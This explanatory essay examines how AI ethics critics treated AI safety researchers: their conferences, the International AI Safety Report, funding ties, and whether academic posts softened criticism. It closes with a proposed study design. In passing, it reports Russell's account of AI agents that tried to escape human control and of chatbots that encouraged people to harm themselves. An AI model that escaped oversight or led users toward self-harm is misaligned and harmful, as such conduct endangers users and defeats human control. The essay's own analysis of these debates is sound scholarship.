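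According to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's account, Crawford spoke about the environment and used Jevons's paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If a chatbot's answer needed half as much electricity but people asked three times as many questions, total use would rise by half. Crawford applied the paradox to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a cheap and capable model. She argued that the model's efficiency would widen access to the technology, which made sustainable design more urgent.

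Her argument does not depend on any view about superintelligence. She brought one of the ethics field's subjects to a safety audience, and neither account describes her repeating her old complaint that the audience was worrying about the wrong thing. SCTY noted that environmental questions were less prominent than other questions at the conference, so it is hard to say that her talk changed the agenda.

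Mitchell's message was closer to the safety researchers' own concerns. She told the conference that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed". An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. She made the same argument in a paper released that month, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the benefits and risks of agents for a range of human values and concludes that risks to people grow as users give up more control.

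Office assistant software illustrates the reasoning. If the software only drafts emails, its user can catch a false statement before anyone else reads it. If it also sends them, the mistake reaches a customer, and if it can pay invoices as well, the mistake may cost money that nobody can recover. This can happen even if the software doesn't want anything, as long as it is sometimes wrong while nobody is checking.

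Bengio and Tegmark reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to SCTY, both wanted "tool AI", meaning constrained systems that help people, instead of artificial general intelligence. Tegmark proposed that regulators inspect the most advanced models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Bengio had become alarmed when he first used ChatGPT and thought such systems could get out of control. Mitchell and her co-authors would restrict the same products, but they did not need to predict that AI would resist human control to justify doing so.

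Some of the coverage made the agreement look closer than it was. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* reports that Russell compared humanity to passengers boarding an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever and has no safety standards. It then lists Mitchell, Hinton and Dragan among those who echoed his "sense of existential urgency". Mitchell did express urgency, but "existential" is the analyst's word. Her paper's abstract calls the risks of full autonomy severe but does not mention extinction.

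The conference programme also included both sides of one of the fields' oldest disagreements. Mitchell's "Stochastic Parrots" paper described language models as systems that stitch words together without any reference to meaning. Hinton argued nearly the opposite in his keynote, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, which he advises. He said that language models handle language much as brains do, adjusting each word to fit its context. To critics who call the models autocomplete, he replied that human memory also works by reconstruction. Hinton spoke remotely, and there is no obvious record of him and Mitchell debating the question.

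Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, also sat on the final panel and said that even unlikely risks deserve serious attention if they could be catastrophic. Kasirzadeh moderated. Irene Solaiman and Giada Pistilli, Mitchell's colleagues at Hugging Face, also took part, and Thema Monroe-White discussed her paper on the psychological harm that generative AI can do to marginalised people.

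An attendee from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the event "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". That seems right for the audience. The ethics speakers were a minority at a conference that Russell led, which makes their decision to speak more notable. But two talks by well-known people do not show that the rest of the ethics field wanted to come.

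### After the first conference

After her talk, Mitchell joined the association's first Council, which develops its policies and guides its strategy. CDAC Network lists her and Sasha Luccioni as members. Both serve on the community committee with Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of AI. Luccioni had criticised the 2023 extinction statement and co-written the paper on autonomous agents.

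A Council seat is better evidence of acceptance than a keynote, because Council members give their time, become partly responsible for the association's policies, and help it recruit others by lending their names. The association now has more than 2,000 members, and its affiliates include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. That institute belongs to the same philosophy faculty that had declined to renew contracts at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

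But Mitchell, Luccioni, Solaiman and Pistilli all worked at Hugging Face. They could have influenced one another's decisions, and the company may have encouraged its staff to take part in such events. Their involvement is therefore weaker evidence about the ethics field than the involvement of four people from four institutions would be.

The second conference opened on 24 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* counted more than 800 researchers from 65 countries over three days. According to The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*, Russell asked the audience to imagine that the world had set tests for advanced AI and that systems had begun to fail them. He described agents that tried to escape human control and people whom chatbot conversations had encouraged to act irrationally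 or harm themselves. Ethics researchers had been warning about the second problem since "Stochastic Parrots" discussed how readily people imagine a mind behind fluent text.

It is less clear who represented the ethics side in 2026. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on AI, human values and social norms, with Sonja Schmer-Galunder of the University of Florida as moderator. Nathan Walker presented an index of AI and human rights. Marc Rotenberg and April Yoder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy discussed governance and democratic values, and Zuzanna Wojciak spoke for WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights. They are researchers and advocates on rights and regulation, and none had led the criticism of AI safety. There is no clear public sign that Mitchell or Crawford spoke again, though Mitchell may have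 attended as a Council member.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a survey of the scientific evidence on advanced AI, and Bengio agreed to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the roughly 100 experts who contributed had the final say over the content.

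Six of the contributors matter here because their own work concerns present harms, or because they had publicly doubted the case for giving priority to catastrophic risk:

| Contributor | Known for | Role in the January 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah Raji | Audits of deployed AI; critic of safety research with Dobbe | Writing group |
| Emma Strubell | Measuring the energy that language models use | Writing group |
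| Hoda Heidari | Research on fairness and accountability in machine learning | Writing group |
| Sayash Kapoor | Criticism of exaggerated claims about AI, with Narayanan | Writing group |
| Arvind Narayanan | Co-author of a 2023 reply to the extinction statement | Senior adviser |
| Alondra Nelson | Leading the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights | Senior adviser |

Members of the writing group drafted the text, while senior advisers, including Russell and Hinton, commented on it. Raji's decision to write is therefore a stronger sign of acceptance than Narayanan's decision to advise, especially since Raji had asked in 2023 why a problem had to be an "existential risk" to matter.

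The scope of Bengio's report made it easier for ethics researchers to take part. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also bias, privacy, job losses, market concentration and environmental damage. Strubell could contribute on energy use without treating it as secondary to extinction. The report brought together subjects that the *AI Now Report* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had divided between them in 2016.

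The report also recorded that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. A contributor could sign such a passage without changing her mind, so contributing to the report is good evidence that these six found Bengio an acceptable chair and the exercise worthwhile, but poor evidence that they had come to share his fears.

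None of the six seems to have publicly disowned or dissented from the report, but in April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that rejects much of the thinking behind the report. They compared AI to electricity, expected its effects to take decades to spread through the economy, and argued that policies meant to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands would concentrate power in a few companies. They thought society should instead become more resilient to attacks and accidents. The essay criticized a view of AI that Bengio and Russell share, but did not question either man's motives.

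They continued to cooperate on the second full edition, which came out in February 2026, again with Bengio as chair. Kapoor, Narayanan and Nelson contributed, and Kasirzadeh joined the writing group. Raji, Strubell and Heidari apparently did not return, but the group changed considerably between editions, so their absence may not have been a protest.

Government sponsorship complicates any comparison. Governments commissioned the report and Britain provided the staff, so contributors were advising ministers as well as working under a professor. Nelson had served in government and might have accepted the same invitation from a different chair. Bengio's reputation may have helped attract critics, but the prospect of many governments reading the report was also attractive.

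### Joint work with donor-funded nonprofits

The writing group for the 2025 report included staff from two nonprofits that relied heavily on Open Philanthropy funding. Ben Garfinkel came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as part of Bostrom's Oxford institute, and Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho came from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development. Raji and Strubell shared a byline with them. The group had about thirty members, so two co-authors may never have worked on the same chapter, but the ethics researchers knew the group was mixed and stayed in it. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers, so their co-authorship figures leave out this kind of cooperation.

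The Bletchley summit itself brought the same kinds of organisation together. The British government's list of participants included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, as well as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The government chose the guests, so AI Now was accepting its invitation, not one from Open Philanthropy.

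The two groups mixed more clearly at a smaller meeting in Sydney in November 2024. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* describes two days of discussion based on the interim version of Bengio's report. The invited speakers included Heidari, Kasirzadeh and Seth Lazar, the philosopher who had written with Narayanan that avoiding extinction was not the most urgent priority. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers with money from Open Philanthropy, was also invited. Lazar and Kidd disagree about what matters most in AI, but both were evidently willing to appear at the same event.

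A few people have worked for the nonprofits directly. Kasirzadeh joined Russell and Bengio on the panel that graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's first *AI Safety Index* in December 2024. She, Gyevnár and Solaiman later advised Tallinn's fund on its Fairness Track. All three try to bridge the fields, and none had campaigned against AI safety, so their participation is little evidence of what Gebru or Bender think.

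As far as public records show, ethics critics have not written a paper with MIRI staff or joined a MIRI project. Critics may have shunned MIRI, whose founder they have treated harshly, but MIRI has also seldom worked with anyone outside its own circle, and ethics researchers had little to contribute to its mathematical research on the goals of hypothetical machines. Earlier in the quarrel, MIRI staff and the critics Crawford and Whittaker did attend the same Asilomar conference.

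### Who stayed away

No ethics critic seems to have publicly refused to work with both university researchers and effective-altruist nonprofits and explained why. An explanation would show whether the critic objected to the subject, the money or the people. It would be even better evidence if a critic had turned down a nonprofit but agreed to work with Russell on the same question.

The best-documented complaint about Bletchley was that the organisers had left people out. In an open letter in October 2023, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and researchers told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit was a missed opportunity and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. People do not usually ask to join a meeting they think is illegitimate, so the letter suggests that many critics objected more to the guest list and the agenda than to discussing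 AI safety with governments.

Gebru, Bender, Hanna and Torres seem the critics most likely to refuse to take part, and none of them appears in the published accounts of the association's conferences or among the writers of Bengio's report. Gebru and Torres regard the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as a dangerous ideology, so they would probably see a conference on how to pursue it safely as part of the problem. But attendance in Paris was by invitation, and the four may not have been invited.

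## Whether academic standing softened the criticism

Critics wrote about Russell more courteously than they wrote about Bostrom or MIRI, and several of them later worked on projects that Russell or Bengio led. One explanation is that critics respected the two men's professorships. The full argument runs like this:

1. AI ethics critics were less hostile to AI safety researchers at universities than to those at donor-funded organisations.
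2. The two groups were otherwise alike in what they claimed, how they behaved in public and how well known they were.
3. Critics knew who held a university post and gave it weight.

Therefore, academic standing softened the criticism.

If critics were no gentler to professors than to other AI safety researchers, there is no difference to explain. If they were gentler, the cause may be some other difference between the groups. If critics paid no attention to university posts, a post could have helped only indirectly, for example by getting a book reviewed in a polite journal.

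### Were critics gentler to university researchers?

Russell's reception is the best evidence that academic standing softened the criticism. Reviewers attacked his definition of intelligence and his examples of disaster but hardly ever his motives, while Gebru and Torres wrote scornfully about MIRI's founder and donors. Bengio also received fairly mild criticism, with Gebru sounding sorry that he had changed his mind.

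Bostrom is the most serious counterexample, because he held an Oxford post throughout the years when critics called him a eugenicist. Hinton, an emeritus professor, faced more personal criticism in 2023 than anyone at the Center for AI Safety did.

The argument that academic standing softened the criticism doesn't explain how critics treated Bostrom and Hinton. Limiting it to eminent computer scientists would exclude Bostrom, a philosopher, but not Hinton, who is more eminent than Russell. Hinton could be excluded too, perhaps because he had spent the previous decade at Google. The argument would then cover only Russell and Bengio, and their cases can't test it because it was narrowed to fit them.

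Critics were not always harsh toward the philanthropically funded organisations. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, studied the forums and prize competitions without attacking anyone's character. Critics were gentler to Russell than to MIRI, but that does not show that they were generally gentler to professors than to nonprofits.

### Were the two groups otherwise alike?

Dafoe and Russell made much the same central claim as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In November 2016, five months after Crawford's essay on white men and superintelligence, they wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that many prominent experts accepted that AI might be an existential risk (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They located the danger in "the unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who gave it objectives, not in a machine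 becoming conscious and malevolent. Allan Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale and later joined Bostrom's institute. Russell has not softened his view. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that companies could build systems that overpower their makers and leave civilisation as "collateral damage".

But Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, and Yudkowsky argued that torturing one person could be the lesser evil. Critics looking for eugenics or alarming moral calculations could find them there, but would find little to use in Russell's mathematical work on off switches.

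The critics also partly share Russell's view of AI companies. In the remarks Fortune reported, he said that the heads of the main companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Gebru and her co-authors also blamed the race on the pursuit of profit, though they would probably think Russell too kind to the executives.

The defender can reply that these differences disappear if we compare only what critics said about the shared claim. Melanie Mitchell's 2019 essay comes close to that comparison, and she was no gentler with Russell than with Bostrom. This is only weak evidence against the argument that academic standing softened the criticism, because both men were at universities.

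### Did critics give the post any weight?

The critics knew about the researchers' academic standing. Dihal praised Russell's long career, and Bender and Hanna called him an influential professor. But critics sometimes held a university post against the researcher who had it. Torres mentioned Oxford to show how far Bostrom's ideas had spread, and the joint reply to the pause letter described academics as largely dependent on Silicon Valley's money. Dihal's respect for Russell affected her tone more than her argument, since she still thought too many people were writing about his subject.

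Russell's professorship could have helped him even if no critic consciously gave it weight. A Berkeley professor who writes a popular book can expect reviews in *Nature* and *Physics Today*, where reviewers usually summarise an argument and then dispute it. A forum writer is more likely to be discussed in an essay about a movement. This indirect effect of academic standing probably explains a good deal of Russell's reception.

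However, Open Philanthropy also recommended $17,000 to a publicity firm, Press Shop, to promote *Human Compatible*. The grant followed the funder's November 2019 support for CHAI, so it probably came too late to prompt Leslie's review or Melanie Mitchell's essay. Still, the grant makes it harder to credit the university alone for the book's reception.

Gebru and Torres's silence about CHAI can be explained without assuming they had any special respect for it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page that introduces their paper, opens with the money big companies spend on artificial general intelligence, and CHAI was not competing to build it.

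### Other explanations

Critics may have objected to effective altruism wherever they found it, and some of their dislike had nothing to do with AI. At an event Truthdig hosted in 2023, Gebru said that using data to decide how to give money had bothered her since somebody described effective altruism to her more than ten years earlier. She thought it too abstract and too far from the people around the giver. Torres also criticised Peter Singer, a philosophy professor and one of the movement's inspirations, for a 1980s book that, in Torres's words, "basically endorsed" infanticide for some disabled babies.

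CHAI is the main problem for this explanation, because effective-altruist donors had awarded it about $18 million by 2022 and critics hardly mentioned it. Critics may plausibly have reacted only to visible ties, such as the office space that Bostrom's institute shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, without looking up grants. That would not explain why they attacked Hinton, who had no comparable ties to the movement, visible or not.

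Critics may have objected to anyone who claimed that AI could cause extinction. The joint reply to the pause letter supports this, since it called hypothetical risks "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism". On that view, merely talking about those risks could make someone look like a longtermist, and Gebru treated Bengio much like one when he wrote about rogue AI.

But critics were also hostile to people who think extinction unlikely. Torres said at the Truthdig event that the "accelerationists", who want to build advanced AI quickly and think it probably won't kill everyone, shared a utopian vision with those who expect doom. Torres joked that the acronym might need to grow to include the newest of them. Predicting extinction is therefore not necessary to provoke hostility, though it may be enough. The explanation also accounts better for who gets criticised than for how harshly,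 since Leslie and Bender both rejected fears of superintelligence but only Bender regularly questioned motives.

Public conduct, such as signing letters with Elon Musk, is one possible explanation for the criticism. Critics were dismayed that the 2023 letters put professors' names beside those of executives. But Russell signed both letters, and the critics who responded in the press did not single him out. Hinton faced his harshest criticism in early May 2023, weeks before he signed the extinction statement. Critics were angry about his silence at Google, which is also conduct. But if conduct includes silence, old emails and whatever else critics disliked, the explanation will fit every case and so explain nothing. The table therefore counts only the letters as conduct.

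Each cell gives the treatment that an explanation predicts and says whether the prediction holds.

| Explanation | CHAI | Future of Humanity Institute | Hinton | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What happened* | *Mostly substantive criticism* | *Often hostile* | *Often hostile and personal* | *Hostile toward its 2023 statement, less so toward the centre* |
| Academic standing softened criticism | Mild: holds | Mild: fails | Mild: fails | Harsh: partly holds |
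| Critics reacted to effective altruism | Harsh: fails | Harsh: holds | Mild: fails | Harsh: partly holds |
| Critics reacted to the extinction claim | Harsh: fails | Harsh: holds | Harsh: holds | Harsh: partly holds |
| Critics reacted to the open letters | Harsh: fails | Mild: fails | Mild in early May 2023: fails | Harsh: holds |

The extinction claim best predicts whether criticism was mild or harsh, failing only for CHAI. Academic standing is the only explanation that correctly predicts CHAI's reception, but it is wrong about the other two university cases. Four cases are too few to make much of this, since coin tosses would predict at least three of the four correctly 5 times in 16.

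Timing may explain why CHAI is the exception. Most of the texts about Russell date from 2019 to 2021, before the open letters of 2023, and critics may have become harsher as fears of superintelligence attracted more headlines and money. Russell's later treatment fits this slightly, because Bender and Hanna placed him in a room of people they accused of vanity. This is the most plausible reading of the four cases, but it shares a weakness with the narrowed claim about computer scientists, because both were put together after the results were known.

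### Did standing raise expectations?

Academic standing could also have sharpened the criticism, because people are more easily let down by someone they respect. For example, Gebru and her co-authors were dismayed at the computing professionals who signed the pause letter.

Whittaker, too, found Hinton's tour of interviews "disappointing". She told Fast Company that he had not supported Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had taken "real risks at a much earlier stage of their careers". Her comparison implies that Hinton, being famous, had less to lose and so a greater duty to speak up. When Hinton said on CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, she replied that this was true "if personal ease is your metric". She thought employees had more power if they stayed and withheld their labour together.

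However, Whittaker was complaining about a senior colleague, not a professor, and Gebru knew Bengio personally. The two women's disappointment may therefore have come from personal acquaintance rather than academic titles. The joint reply is better evidence that standing mattered, since its authors can't have known most of the letter's signatories, but the reply expressed dismay at company engineers as well as academics.

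If academic standing softened some criticism and sharpened some, the two effects could cancel out. For example, if a professorship made 20 of every 100 remarks milder and another 20 harsher by the same amount, the average harshness would not change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the professorship had no effect.

### Why this is a weak natural experiment

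Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, gives three conditions for a natural experiment:

- The researcher neither designs nor carries out the sorting.
- The researcher does not know how likely each possible arrangement of the groups was.
- An outside event, beyond the direct control of the people or places studied, gave each of them some chance of ending up in either group.

A comparison of professors and nonprofit staff easily meets the first two conditions, as would almost any study of existing records, but it fails the last. Titiunik contrasts such cases with a reform in Copenhagen. In 1996, officials there picked four of the city's fifteen districts to run their own local administrations for four years, and an economist later compared turnout in those districts with turnout in the others. The districts differed in size and character, but officials could plausibly have picked any of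 them, and no district could simply select itself.

AI safety researchers mostly chose for themselves whether to work at universities. Yudkowsky, who never attended university, had practically no chance of a Berkeley professorship, and Russell was never likely to give his up to write for a forum. Such choices usually reflect traits that also affect how critics respond. A cautious writer who is comfortable with peer review, for example, may be more likely both to become a professor and to receive polite replies wherever he works. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of academic standing, and Open Philanthropy made it harder by funding Russell partly for his reputation.

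Even an outside event would not guarantee a fair comparison. Titiunik points out that nobody controls an earthquake, but earthquakes destroy more huts than concrete buildings, so the people who lose their homes were probably poorer already. In *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* (2012), Sekhon and Titiunik examined four published natural experiments in which chance had assigned the groups, and found that the comparisons still needed doubtful extra assumptions.

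In April 2024, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom lost his university base without choosing to. This was the closest thing to an outside event in the dispute, but comparing what critics wrote about him before and after is a weak test of whether academic standing softened their criticism. The TESCREAL paper appeared two days before the closure, and critics had made up their minds about him long before that. He also lost his institute and colleagues along with his title, so even a sudden change in tone would not show which loss had caused it.

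The same difficulty affects Russell. In *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences*, Dunning lists three questions for judging these studies: how plausible it is that the sorting was as good as random, how credible the statistical model is, and how relevant the intervention is to the question. Here the "intervention" is a university post, which combines a title, a secure salary, peer review and students, and in Russell's case it came with a famous textbook.

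*Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki, names Open Philanthropy and Musk as key funders of a group of organisations that includes both CHAI and the Future of Life Institute. This overlap helps in testing whether a university post made a difference among organisations that took similar money. It is a serious problem for testing whether critics preferred universities to donor-funded organisations, because CHAI was both.

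The surviving record also overrepresents hostile remarks, because reporters and other critics are more likely to repeat them. Suppose critics made 100 remarks about a famous professor and 100 about a nonprofit director, and 10 in each group were hostile. If reporters quoted five of the hostile remarks about the professor but only one about the director, readers would conclude that critics were harsher to professors, although critics had treated the two alike. Something like this may have happened to Hinton, since reporters sought out his critics the week he left Google.

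### A better test

A better study would choose its critics before looking at what they had said about Russell or MIRI. One rule could include everyone who has published at FAccT or AIES and mentioned AI safety in a paper. That list would be fairly easy to compile because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their annotated data, and about a quarter of their 1,775 ethics papers mention AI safety. The rule might miss Torres, so the study would need another for critics who write mainly for magazines or the public, such as anyone whom three national newspapers have quoted on AI safety.

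The researchers would then collect everything these critics said about AI safety researchers from 2016 to 2026, including complete interviews, recorded talks, social media posts and mild remarks that nobody repeated. Research papers would not be enough, because they seem to contain little open conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model label how 163 papers treated particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 labels, 71 percent marked an endorsement and only 1.36 percent, about 17, marked a challenge. These figures are only suggestive, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check the labels against independent human judgment, and a paper can attack people without disputing a risk.

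One group of coders would record each target's job, main funder and claim as of the date of the remark, because these can change. Hinton left Google in 2023, Bostrom left Oxford in 2024 and Bengio started a nonprofit in 2025.

An assistant would replace names, titles and employers with neutral words, and other coders would then judge the tone of each remark without being told the target. Some targets would still be identifiable, since many readers would recognise Hinton in "autumn-years redemption tour". The coders should therefore guess who each remark is about, and the researchers should report separately on the remarks where the coders guessed correctly.

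The coders would record separately whether a remark disputes a claim, attributes a motive, denies someone's legitimacy or expresses disappointment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took useful precautions when they classified risks by hand, such as showing papers in random order and shuffling the list of categories. Their scores for engagement and integration agreed only moderately with the model's at first, so coders in a new study should practise on a sample and publish their level of agreement before they discuss differences.

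The researchers would then match pairs of targets by claim and year. For example, they might compare a critic's remarks about a professor and a nonprofit researcher who both warned of extinction in 2023. Comparing remarks by the same critic would keep a few especially harsh writers, such as Gebru and Torres, from deciding the result.

The comparison would count only pairs in which the critic was hostile to one person and not the other. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs differed in this way. If critics were hostile only to the nonprofit researcher in 21 of them and only to the professor in 9, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.04. A split of 20 to 10 would give about 0.10, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference. The threshold should be stricter than usual because one critic could supply many pairs.

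Researchers should also write down in advance what each explanation predicts for these pairs:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Academic standing softened criticism | Critics attribute bad motives to the professor less often, even when both people have the same funder |
| Critics reacted to effective altruism | Critics are harsher to whoever has closer ties to the movement, wherever that person works |
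| Critics reacted to the extinction claim | Critics treat both people alike, since both made the claim |
| Critics reacted to the open letters | Critics are harsher only when one person signed and the other did not |

Co-authorship could provide another measure. Roytburg and Miller have already mapped who writes papers with whom. Researchers could add each safety author's employer to that map and check whether ethics researchers write more often with safety researchers at universities than with those at nonprofits. They would have to account for nonprofit staff probably publishing fewer conference papers, and so having fewer chances to co-author one.

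The study should also record who funds the critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether some sources of funding encourage confrontation more than cooperation, and a list of critics and their funders would allow a first answer. The hardest gap to fill would be the shortage of professors who warn of extinction and have never taken effective-altruist money. With so few of them, even a complete record of the critics' remarks could not fully separate the effect of an academic post from the effect of funding.
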